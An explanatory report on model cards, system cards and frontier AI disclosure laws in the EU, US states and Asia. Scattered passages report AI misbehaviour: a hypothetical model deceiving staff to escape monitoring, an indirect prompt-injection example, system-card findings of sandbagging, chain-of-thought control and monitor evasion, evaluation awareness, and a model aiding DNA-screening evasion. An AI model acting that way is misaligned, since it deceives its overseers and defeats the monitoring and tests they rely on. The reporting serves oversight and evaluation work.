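| Model card | all frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | same | same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
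| Incident reports | all frontier developers | same | same |
| Audit logs | no | no | no |
| Safety framework | large developers | large developers | large developers |
| Further duties for large developers | summaries of risks from in-house use | the same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs | the same, plus a disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly outside audit |

SB 53 names no start date, so it took effect under California's default rule on 1 January 2026. CSIS mistakenly gives January 2027.

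A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model that will cross the threshold, not when it releases one. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue but not investment. A startup could therefore raise $10 billion and train a model above the threshold without needing a safety framework, as long as its revenue stayed under $500 million, but it would still have to provide a short model card and incident reports.

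The model card is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models it uses in-house, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. The public may not know these models exist, and even the state receives only a summary of whatever assessments the company chose to do.

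New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The disclosure statement it requires is closer to a company registration than to a model card, since a large developer must name its owners and contact people and renew the statement every two years.

Illinois departs furthest from the common text by requiring outside audits, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as a first for a US state AI law. The auditors will check whether a large developer follows the law and its own framework, and the developer must publish the auditors' report with redactions.

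Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since a company that offers its models nationwide has to satisfy all of them. That is a fair description for the few developers the laws cover, and the three definitions of a critical safety incident, for example, are almost identical. But the standard doesn't apply to Tallis or the hospital, and it may soon be out of date. California requires its Department of Technology to advise each year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit.

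### South Korea and China

South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, combines the EU's focus on sensitive uses with the US states' compute threshold. Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance when a service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and to label generated content. Article 32 covers the largest systems, for which the implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Their operators must assess risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

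High-impact AI includes systems for health care, loan decisions and hiring. Under Article 34 of the Korean act, companies that provide these systems must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing that they did so. These documents resemble the EU's technical file more than a published model card, because companies write them mainly for officials. Companies must also be ready to deal with incidents, but the act has no general counterpart to the EU's Article 73 that would require them to notify the government of each one.

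China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, with no computation threshold. They exclude companies that only develop or use the technology internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The closest equivalent to incident reporting is a duty to stop illegal content, correct the model and then notify the authorities. Separate labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require a log only when a provider gives a user AI-generated content without a visible label. The log must record who received the content.

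A developer can therefore owe "incident reports" under both EU and Chinese rules without having to report any event under both. A medical chatbot giving a patient dangerous but lawful advice is mainly an issue under the EU rules, while a chatbot producing banned political speech is an issue under the Chinese rules.

### One developer in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company called Harrow developed the language model behind Tallis's tool. Harrow has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the EU code. In March 2027 it releases a new version of the model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in the EU, California and New York. Harrow is well above every threshold, so it owes the full set of developer duties in all three places.

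| What Harrow owes | Where | Can one document serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | all three | yes, with an extra part for the EU |
| Model card | all three | one public card for both states, and a confidential file for the EU |
| Summary of training data | EU and California | perhaps, but the EU prescribes a template |
| Copyright policy | EU | no counterpart in the state frontier laws |
| Summaries of risks from in-house use | California and New York | yes, sent to two offices |
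| Incident reports | all three | often for the two states, rarely for the EU |
| Disclosure statement | New York | no |

California's training-data duty comes from a separate law on generative AI, which SB 53 left in place. Harrow must also tell the Commission that training its model took more than 10^25 operations, and its own chatbot must comply with Article 50.

Model card duties are the easiest to combine. California and New York ask for the same items in almost the same words, and both accept a system card that contains them. The EU file includes details that Harrow would not want to publish, such as the exact size of the model. Harrow can keep one master file and extract the public card from it, much as it could with a common format that had local fields.

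The safety framework takes slightly more work. Both states list the same ten topics, but California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework written for New York should satisfy California too. For the EU, Harrow would add a section on risks to society.

Incident reports are harder to reuse across jurisdictions. The two states use the same definition and require the same four facts, so a report that meets New York's shorter deadline will normally be early enough for California too. The EU uses a different list of harms. If the model deceived Harrow's staff to escape monitoring, and this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, both states would require a report. The EU might not count it as a serious incident if nobody was hurt. If the model led employers to discriminate against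 thousands of applicants, the EU might require a report for a violation of fundamental rights, but the two states would not.

Few of these duties directly conflict, so Harrow can usually comply by following the strictest version. For example, if it keeps its documents for the ten years the EU requires, it also covers the five years for which the states require unredacted originals. Harrow has to be more careful about what it keeps secret. California and New York both let it redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why, but they forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Harrow gave the AI Office a much gloomier assessment than the one on its public card, the confidential file could become evidence against it in either state.

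A true conflict is more likely to come from the US federal government. CSIS reports that in June 2026 it barred non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. If a similar order covered Harrow's model when European officials asked to examine it, the company might be unable to comply with both the order and the request.

Harrow would save more work if one government accepted compliance with another's rules. California and New York can each accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own, although New York would still want copies of the reports. Congress has not passed a law that would qualify, and neither state has a similar provision for EU rules. Under a separate bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet a state requirement by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules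 of the EU code, which Harrow has already signed.

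## What goes into a model card

Harrow's documents for the EU, California and New York differ in content, but they cover many of the topics in the nine-part model card that Mitchell and colleagues set out in 2018.

| Part | What the developer writes | What a reader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | who built the model, when, which version and type, the licence, a contact address | whether this is the version in use, and whom to ask about a fault |
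| Intended use | the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | whether to consider the model for this job at all |
| Factors | groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance | whether the developer thought about conditions like the reader's own |
| Metrics | the kinds of error measured, and the cut-off applied | whether the scores count the mistakes that matter here |
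| Evaluation data | the test data, and the reasons for choosing it | whether the test resembles the reader's own cases |
| Training data | the same for the training data, or at least the mix of groups in it | which biases the model may have picked up |
| Quantitative analyses | results for each group and for combinations of groups | whether the model works well enough for everyone it will affect |
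| Ethical considerations | sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | whether the use needs extra precautions |
| Caveats and recommendations | what remains untested | what to test before relying on the model |

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, the first for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended-use section excludes detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how faces looked, not what the subjects felt. A company that wanted to score video interviews for enthusiasm could reject the model after reading that line.

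The factors part has two prompts, one for everything that might affect performance and one for what the developer tested. For the smile detector, the first list includes race, skin type, camera and lighting. The second includes only gender and age, because the public set of celebrity photographs used for testing had no labels for the rest. The lists show readers that nobody has checked whether the model works equally well on dark and light skin. Readers could easily mistake the lack of a test for a finding that it does.

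Metrics matter because a model can make two kinds of error. If Tallis's tool rejects a strong applicant, that is a false negative, and if it passes a weak one, that is a false positive. Maria has reason to worry about false negatives, while a hospital with plenty of applicants may care more about false positives. The balance between them depends on the cut-off. If Tallis measured its errors with a cut-off of 40 and the hospital raises it to 60, the published error rates no longer apply to the hospital's applicants. Mitchell and colleagues wanted digital cards to have a slider that shows the error rates at every cut-off.

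"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends evaluating a model on a second test set of harder cases. A model meant for a workplace where most people are alike might do well on a sample of the staff but badly on older people or visitors. The paper asks for less detail about training data, since it may be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement. Its second example, a card for a model that rates how toxic online comments are, uses that exception. Training data is still one of the things developers are least willing to describe.

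The last part, on caveats, makes the developer responsible for telling readers what they should not conclude. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* applies the same principle to explanations of individual decisions. A rejected loan applicant might learn that she would get the loan if she saved a certain amount, but that this may no longer hold if she changes jobs in the meantime.

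### Results by group

In designing the model card, Mitchell and colleagues cared most about breaking results down by group. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 cases and it gets 500 wrong.

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 9,000 | 300 | 3.3% |
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The overall error rate of 5% is accurate, but neither group has that rate. People in the smaller group are six times as likely to get a wrong result as people in the larger group. The overall rate can even improve while the smaller group's rate gets worse. If an update cuts the larger group's errors from 300 to 150 and raises the smaller group's from 200 to 250, the total falls from 500 to 400, or 4%, while the smaller group's error rate rises from 20% to 25%.

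Checking one characteristic at a time can miss differences between groups defined by two. Imagine 1,000 people in each of four categories, with 50 errors among younger women, 150 among older women, 150 among younger men and 50 among older men. The error rate is 10% for women, for men, for the young and for the old, so a card with separate results for sex and age would show no difference, even though older women get three times as many wrong results as older men. Mitchell and colleagues took this concern from a failed discrimination suit against General Motors in 1976. The judges saw that the company employed women as secretaries and Black people in its factories, but missed that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, which left no jobs for Black women.

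Finer categories also leave fewer cases in each, which makes the results less certain. With 200 errors in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%. With 20 errors in 100 cases, the rate is still 20%, but the interval widens to between 12% and 28%. This is why the design includes error bars. A developer also has to know who belongs to which group, and collecting that information can intrude on people's privacy. Mitchell and colleagues preferred labels people had chosen for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as someone else's impression.

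The toxicity card shows what such a breakdown can reveal. The testers put different identity terms into the same template sentences. The first version of the model performed poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a problem some users had already noticed. After the developers worked on it, the fifth version's results were much more even. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a routine card might have exposed the fault before release, which is plausible because the test needed no data from users.

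### From model card to system card

The 2018 design suits a model with one task and answers that can be marked right or wrong. A general-purpose language model has neither. Tallis uses Harrow's model to rank nurses, while other customers use it to write software or summarise contracts. Harrow cannot measure an error rate for uses it doesn't know about. Developers of such models still describe intended uses and publish test scores, but most of a modern system card covers how much damage the model could do and what would prevent it.

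Dangerous-capability tests measure the most a model can do in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, often with its safeguards switched off. Unlike in the original design, a high score is a bad result, and the developer compares it with thresholds set in its own safety framework. Different companies' cards now resemble each other in this respect. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the card has chapters on biological threats, cyber risks, safeguards and the safety of agents, all of which have counterparts at OpenAI.

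The document now describes a system, not just a model, because safeguards affect what a product will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so it refuses some requests that Mythos will help with. A card limited to the underlying model would omit this difference.

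System cards also report on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Besides testing for harmful answers, as it would with a chatbot, a developer must test whether an agent deletes files, spends money without permission or gets around a restriction, and whether it reports honestly on its work.

The last addition is outside testing. Mitchell and colleagues recommended audits and adversarial testing by third parties as separate tools to use alongside the card, but developers now include some of the results in the card itself. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, gives an unusually clear timetable in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One test measured whether the model would help someone get dangerous DNA past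 the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them.

OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have got this help. But SecureBio points out that someone might bypass the filters, or that OpenAI might disable them for trusted customers. The testers had only 18 days, and OpenAI chose whom to invite. Still, they found a fault that OpenAI corrected before release, which a document written afterwards could not have achieved.

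### A system card in practice

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. Mitchell and colleagues had imagined model cards of one or two pages, but in the PDF of OpenAI's card, the chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

The card opens with seven main findings, and the first is that Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is the most important fact in the document for governments and anyone who defends a computer network.

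The next chapters are short and cover training and OpenAI's internal use of the model. OpenAI discloses little about the training data beyond saying that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The chapter on internal use is more informative. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which it used tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. The original design did not cover such measures because it was based on the assumption that the risks began with release.

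The chapters on safety and robustness contain most of the familiar kind of test result. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts and ran many of the tests without the finished product's safeguards, so the failure rates are much higher than a typical user would see. These rates measure one layer of protection, and readers also need the chapters on safeguards to judge the product.

One of these scores, resistance to indirect prompt injection, matters directly to a company like Tallis. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a line of white text in a job application telling the model to rank the applicant first. OpenAI reports that the rate at which its models resisted such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that about 2 attacks in 1,000 succeed instead of 38. Tallis can use the published rates to make a rough estimate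 of its own risk. If 100 applicants each made one attempt, with the same independent chance of success, the probability that all of them failed would rise from about 2% to 81%. Ordinary applicants would probably do worse than OpenAI's automated attacker, and real attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once can spread.

The alignment chapter covers whether the model does what its developer and users intend. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In these simulations, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit, contributed outside evaluations.

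In the following chapter, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before answering. This is a change for the worse because OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading those notes. When testers instructed it to, Astra could perform below its ability without being caught, and it evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in some sabotage tests. OpenAI's decision to include these results suggests that it does not treat the card purely as advertising.

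The card is much less helpful on differences by sex or race, the concern that started the practice of writing model cards. None of the first nine chapters has a heading on the subject, although OpenAI does report separate safety results for users under 18. Tallis could learn a good deal about Astra's ability to attack a power company's network, but would have to run its own tests to find out whether the model ranks men above women. The studies of completed cards address how often developers leave out such information.

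Cards are also difficult to compare over time. OpenAI advises against comparing Astra's scores with those in earlier cards because the tests and grading methods keep changing. The order of the sections changes too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published 11 weeks later, puts the assessment of dangerous capabilities near the beginning.

Even an unchanged score can be ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. He may be right, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

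### How the law divided the card

Anyone can read a system card, so a developer must write it with competitors and attackers in mind. European rules deal with this by dividing the material among several documents for different readers.

The EU code's *Model Documentation Form* limits who may receive each item and gives some recipients less precise figures than others. The table shows this for an invented model.

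| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, in operations | 2.4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | nothing |
| Size of training data, in tokens (pieces of words) | 5.4 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 | nothing |
| Training time | number of days, and of chip-days | a range, such as 3 to 6 months | nothing |
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10^10 | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
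| Energy used in training | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |
| Intended uses | full description | full description | full description |

Downstream companies receive their column of the form without asking. The authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it, so in many cases officials may never read the form. Each request must state its legal basis and be limited to what is strictly necessary.

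Rounding the figures protects less than it appears to. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the invented model, that gives 6 × (7.3 × 10^10) × (5.4 × 10^13), or about 2.4 × 10^25, so the AI Office can check the developer's figures against one another. A national authority can do the same calculation with its rounded numbers and get a result between roughly 1.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. That range is much narrower than "10^25", which could mean anything from 1 to almost 10 times that amount. The rule works less well for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Tallis cannot do the calculation because it doesn't know the size of the training data.

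Downstream companies are not told how much computation was used to train the model, so Tallis would have to ask before it could work out whether its fine-tuning was heavy enough to make it a provider.

The more serious gap is that the form has no field for test results. It has fields for architecture, data, energy and licences, with a recommended length of 20 words for some answers and 400 for others. Mitchell and colleagues built their card around error rates, but this official successor includes none. If Tallis wants to know how well the model handles applications in Dutch, it must rely on the developer's promise in the *Transparency Chapter* to answer further questions, and that promise is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

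Test results appear in a separate document, the Model Report, which only developers of models with systemic risk must write. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable and to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to those risks. They must also describe how they ran and scored each test, and compare the model's risks with and without its safeguards.

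They must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The examples help readers check what a score means. A score of 90% on a test of refusals could mean that the model firmly declined 90% of the requests, or that the grading software counted answers as refusals when they were vague but still helped the user. A reader might notice such an error in the examples, but if a fault affects one answer in ten, five examples will more often than not include no instance of it.

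Developers send the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report without delay. Developers have to publish a summary of the report, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as no riskier than an earlier one already judged safe.

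California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a single document, a model card that the law calls a "transparency report", before or when they make a new model available. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages supported, the types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer could complete it in an afternoon, and it is hardly more demanding than the short label that Perault proposed.

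Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The statute limits catastrophic risk to the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or loss of control. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected every applicant over age 50 would fall outside that definition. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to disclose training data or error rates. OpenAI could therefore publish a far shorter document than the Astra card without breaking this part of California's law.

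### When a model changes

A card describes one version of a model, and developers change their models often. Mitchell and colleagues wanted an updated card with every release. The laws are less strict, and they differ on what counts as a change.

Suppose Harrow gives its model a web browser without retraining it. Under SB 53, it must publish a new transparency report only if the model is now "substantially modified". The statute doesn't define the phrase but requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. Harrow can therefore set its own threshold, as long as it publishes that threshold. A smaller frontier developer needs no framework, so it doesn't have to publish a threshold.

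Under the EU code, Harrow must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been seriously undermined. The European Commission gives new tools as one example, and Harrow would have to finish the update before releasing the browser feature. Harrow might also have to update the report when its own model had not changed, for example if a competitor's similar model came close to causing a serious incident. California has no equivalent requirement for its transparency report.

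The code also requires Harrow to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model will replace them within a month. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why, and the AI Office must have access within five business days of the update's approval. Harrow has to revise the simpler Model Documentation Form only when the relevant information changes. Downstream companies are entitled to the latest version of the form, and Harrow has 14 days to answer their further questions, barring exceptional circumstances.

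Companies document smaller changes in several ways, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026. The Astra card of 3 September had a change log with entries on three later dates that month, when OpenAI corrected health scores distorted by a configuration error, removed a chart it considered confusing, and added appendices on two smaller models, Sol and Luna, and on a new kind of always-on agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) then gave the smaller models a separate update on 7 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 got a full card of its own in November. A customer who used Sol throughout the autumn would have needed to consult three documents, the first named after a different model.

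Change logs help readers keep track of corrections to a model card. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" in the labels of several figures. Since the two products have different safeguards, a reader of the first version could have credited the results to the wrong one.

If Maria challenges her rejection two years later, the hospital's log might show which version of the model scored her, but that helps only if somebody still has the documentation for that version. Under the *Transparency Chapter*, developers keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. The period runs from the model's launch, not the date of each document, so if Harrow replaces a form in the ninth year, it could discard the old one a year later. Ten years should still be long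 enough for most complaints about hiring.

### Who should see the full version

One argument for giving different readers different amounts of detail is that it protects trade secrets. A competitor that knew the size of a successful model's training data, the amount of computation used and the main design choices would have something close to a recipe, which could save it a great deal of money. A company may also write less down if it expects publication, and it can be franker with an office that has a legal duty of confidentiality.

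The risk of misuse is the better argument for confidentiality. If SecureBio had published its first findings on 30 October, it would have revealed a weakness that OpenAI had not yet corrected. It published on 2 December, after the correction and the release, when the same information could help researchers and was of little use to an attacker. This example supports withholding some findings, but only temporarily. Most documents under the EU code are confidential with no date for later release, though there seems to be little reason to keep a corrected weakness secret for as long as an uncorrected one.

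Critics reply that outsiders cannot check the claims that matter most. Mitchell and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results. Graded disclosure makes the problem worse for readers without full access. The public summary of a Model Report may include the conclusion that a risk is acceptable, while only the AI Office receives the test methods and sample answers that a specialist would need to dispute it. SB 53 is better in one respect, because developers must normally describe and justify each redaction, so readers at least know that something is missing, whereas the code has no such rule for its public summaries.

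In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises a gap in Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the card gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore know that the alignment results may be distorted but can't correct for it. Anthropic may not be hiding this information, since it may never have measured the effect. An outsider noticed the gap within days, which is also a reason to let more people read the details.

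Confidential disclosure also depends on the few people who receive it. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but warned that it had too few, and wanted its AI safety unit expanded to 100 people. If the unit is too busy to examine a Model Report closely, nobody else outside the company can do so.

The two sides often argue about different items. A competitor would value the exact amount of training computation, but Maria and most safety researchers can do without it. A weakness in a safeguard should stay confidential until the developer has dealt with it. But the number of cases in a test, the scoring method, the error rates for different groups and the share of tests that the model recognised as tests would seldom help a competitor or an attacker. Without these details, a reader cannot judge whether a reassuring result means anything.

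## How complete model cards are in practice

Readers most need a model card's test results and limitations before relying on a model, but these are among the sections developers most often omit. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *What's documented in AI?*, using cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers publicly share AI models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. The researchers' software searched each card for keywords typical of each section.

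| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but the average card had only 191 words. Only about 7% of all models on the site had a card with an evaluation section, and in those sections developers tended to give one score for the whole test set instead of results by group.

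The imbalance was growing, as the share of cards with a training section rose from week to week while the shares for most other sections fell. Environmental impact was an exception, but in 542 of the 639 cards that covered it, the tool that built the model had automatically inserted stock text reporting the emissions.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card affects a model's downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, which took about 40 minutes per card. The team uploaded the cards in two batches and compared the change in downloads, using the three weeks before and after, with the change for 92 similar models. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no clear change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%,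 against 2.4% for the comparison models.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but they uploaded the batches only a week apart, so both three-week periods included the holiday. The evidence that cards increase downloads is therefore weak, and download counts can't show whether people chose more suitable models.

### How an index score is made

The best-known measure of major companies' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name to track whether developers were becoming more or less open. Model cards are only one of the disclosures it counts.

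*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. Most of the questions are new or rewritten for this latest edition, with 34 on resources, 30 on the model and 36 on its use. The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

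| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average probably overstates the change. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, a company can no longer earn a point by saying that its model generates text. In addition, Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports that the researchers compile score about half as much as companies' own, partly because a company can use its report to release information that outsiders could not have found.

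Some of the decline is real, though. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse in 2025. In 2024 OpenAI named its computing supplier and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this in 2025. IBM gained 31 points under the stricter questions, so companies can answer them if they choose to.

One question is whether the developer tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release. IBM answered with scores for seven kinds of harm, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. IBM, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI received the point, and the other nine companies did not.

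IBM's point shows only that it published figures, not that the figures are correct, that the test was a good one, or that 0.81 is safe enough for a hospital. A developer gets the same point for publishing seven numbers as for a hundred pages of results. A zero is just as hard to interpret, because the company may have run no tests, kept the results to itself, or published them a month late. A developer can even earn points for information it doesn't have. If it trains a model in a rented data centre and doesn't know how much energy that took, it can usually get the point by saying so and naming the company that does know.

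Of the 13 companies, only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the test questions can reproduce memorized answers, so readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

### Different questions, different rankings

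In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring. For each topic, their software searches the web for what the developer has published and passes the results to three language models, which each label the coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent. The software then uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

In the Atlas, safety tests count for 25 points out of 100, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks for 20, and training data for 15. The biggest losses were on deceptive behaviour, which is worth four points per model. The 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available on this topic, or about three-quarters. They lost 62% of the points on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% on child safety.

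xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas but only 14 out of 100 in the index. The two projects examined different models, but the choice of questions matters too. A third of the index concerns data, computing power and other resources, while the comparable topics in the Atlas are worth 20 points. A company that writes at length about safety tests and very little about its data will do well in the Atlas and badly in the index.

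The Atlas's automation is a reason for caution. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for the search stage of their own work on six companies. For each company, the agent found information the human team had missed on an average of 13 questions and missed information the team had found on an average of eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check what it found. The Atlas replaces that check with a vote among three language models.

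A newer comparison comes from Bundesdruckerei, a technology company owned by the German state. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, scored 39 language models on 21 questions about the documentation the EU AI Act calls for. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Developers earned 97% of the available points for describing a model's architecture but only 11.5% for computing power and energy. The highest-scoring model, Apertus 70B from the Swiss AI project, got 38, and its developers had designed it with the Act in mind.

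Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People can download and run these models but can't find out what data they were trained on.

All these scores depend on a list of what developers should disclose. *Model Cards Revisited* extracted 43 requirements from 26 ethical guidelines and other documents, then checked ten cards against them. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to popular models. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None covered explainability or described how the developer would keep the model accurate as conditions changed. Ten cards are a small sample, but ordinary cards are probably no better, since half of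 these had been chosen as good examples.

### Late, missing and thin cards

Some developers publish a model's card after its release, or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the first version as experimental, and published the card in April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

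In the first two cases, the company decided for itself which releases needed a card. California's frontier law now prohibits publishing a card late, so calling a model experimental would probably not justify delaying its card once the public could use it. OpenAI's reason would still be valid for any model below the law's computation threshold.

Other companies publish a card but say less in it than they used to. Meta published a card for Llama 4 but no technical report, whereas its Llama 2 report had set out the kinds of request the model should refuse. Wan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o3 card contains much less than its GPT-4 card about how the company enforces its usage rules.

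By late 2026, cards for leading models were common and often very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents into trading cards, covers 28 model cards from nine developers and lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. That is almost 150 times the length of the average card on Hugging Face in 2022. The collection includes only models with cards, so it can't show how many were released without one.

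### Who uses the cards

In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 32% of ordinary users of generative AI were aware of model cards, compared with 76% of people who build AI products and 70% of those who work on policy. The share who have read one is presumably lower in each group. Users who knew about system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

Users want some of the information that cards contain. Smith and colleagues asked users to choose the three most useful transparency features in two situations. For an everyday question, 12% chose limits on what the system should be used for, compared with 44% for a health question. Someone worried about a symptom needs to see these limits next to the answer and is unlikely to look for them in a long document on the developer's website.

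Builders had to choose between models for a product. For this task, 77% picked at least one feature such as training data information, independent audits or public documentation, compared with 56% for the everyday question. Tallis faces the same kind of choice, and model cards suit it much better than the everyday question.

Model cards are less helpful after something has gone wrong. In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) started with 135 incidents from January 2022 to March 2024 in a public database, all with reports that mentioned data. Removing duplicates and unclear cases left 54 AI systems. For 29 of these, including driving software, face recognition and recommendation systems, they could not identify the model involved, so they could not find the right documentation.

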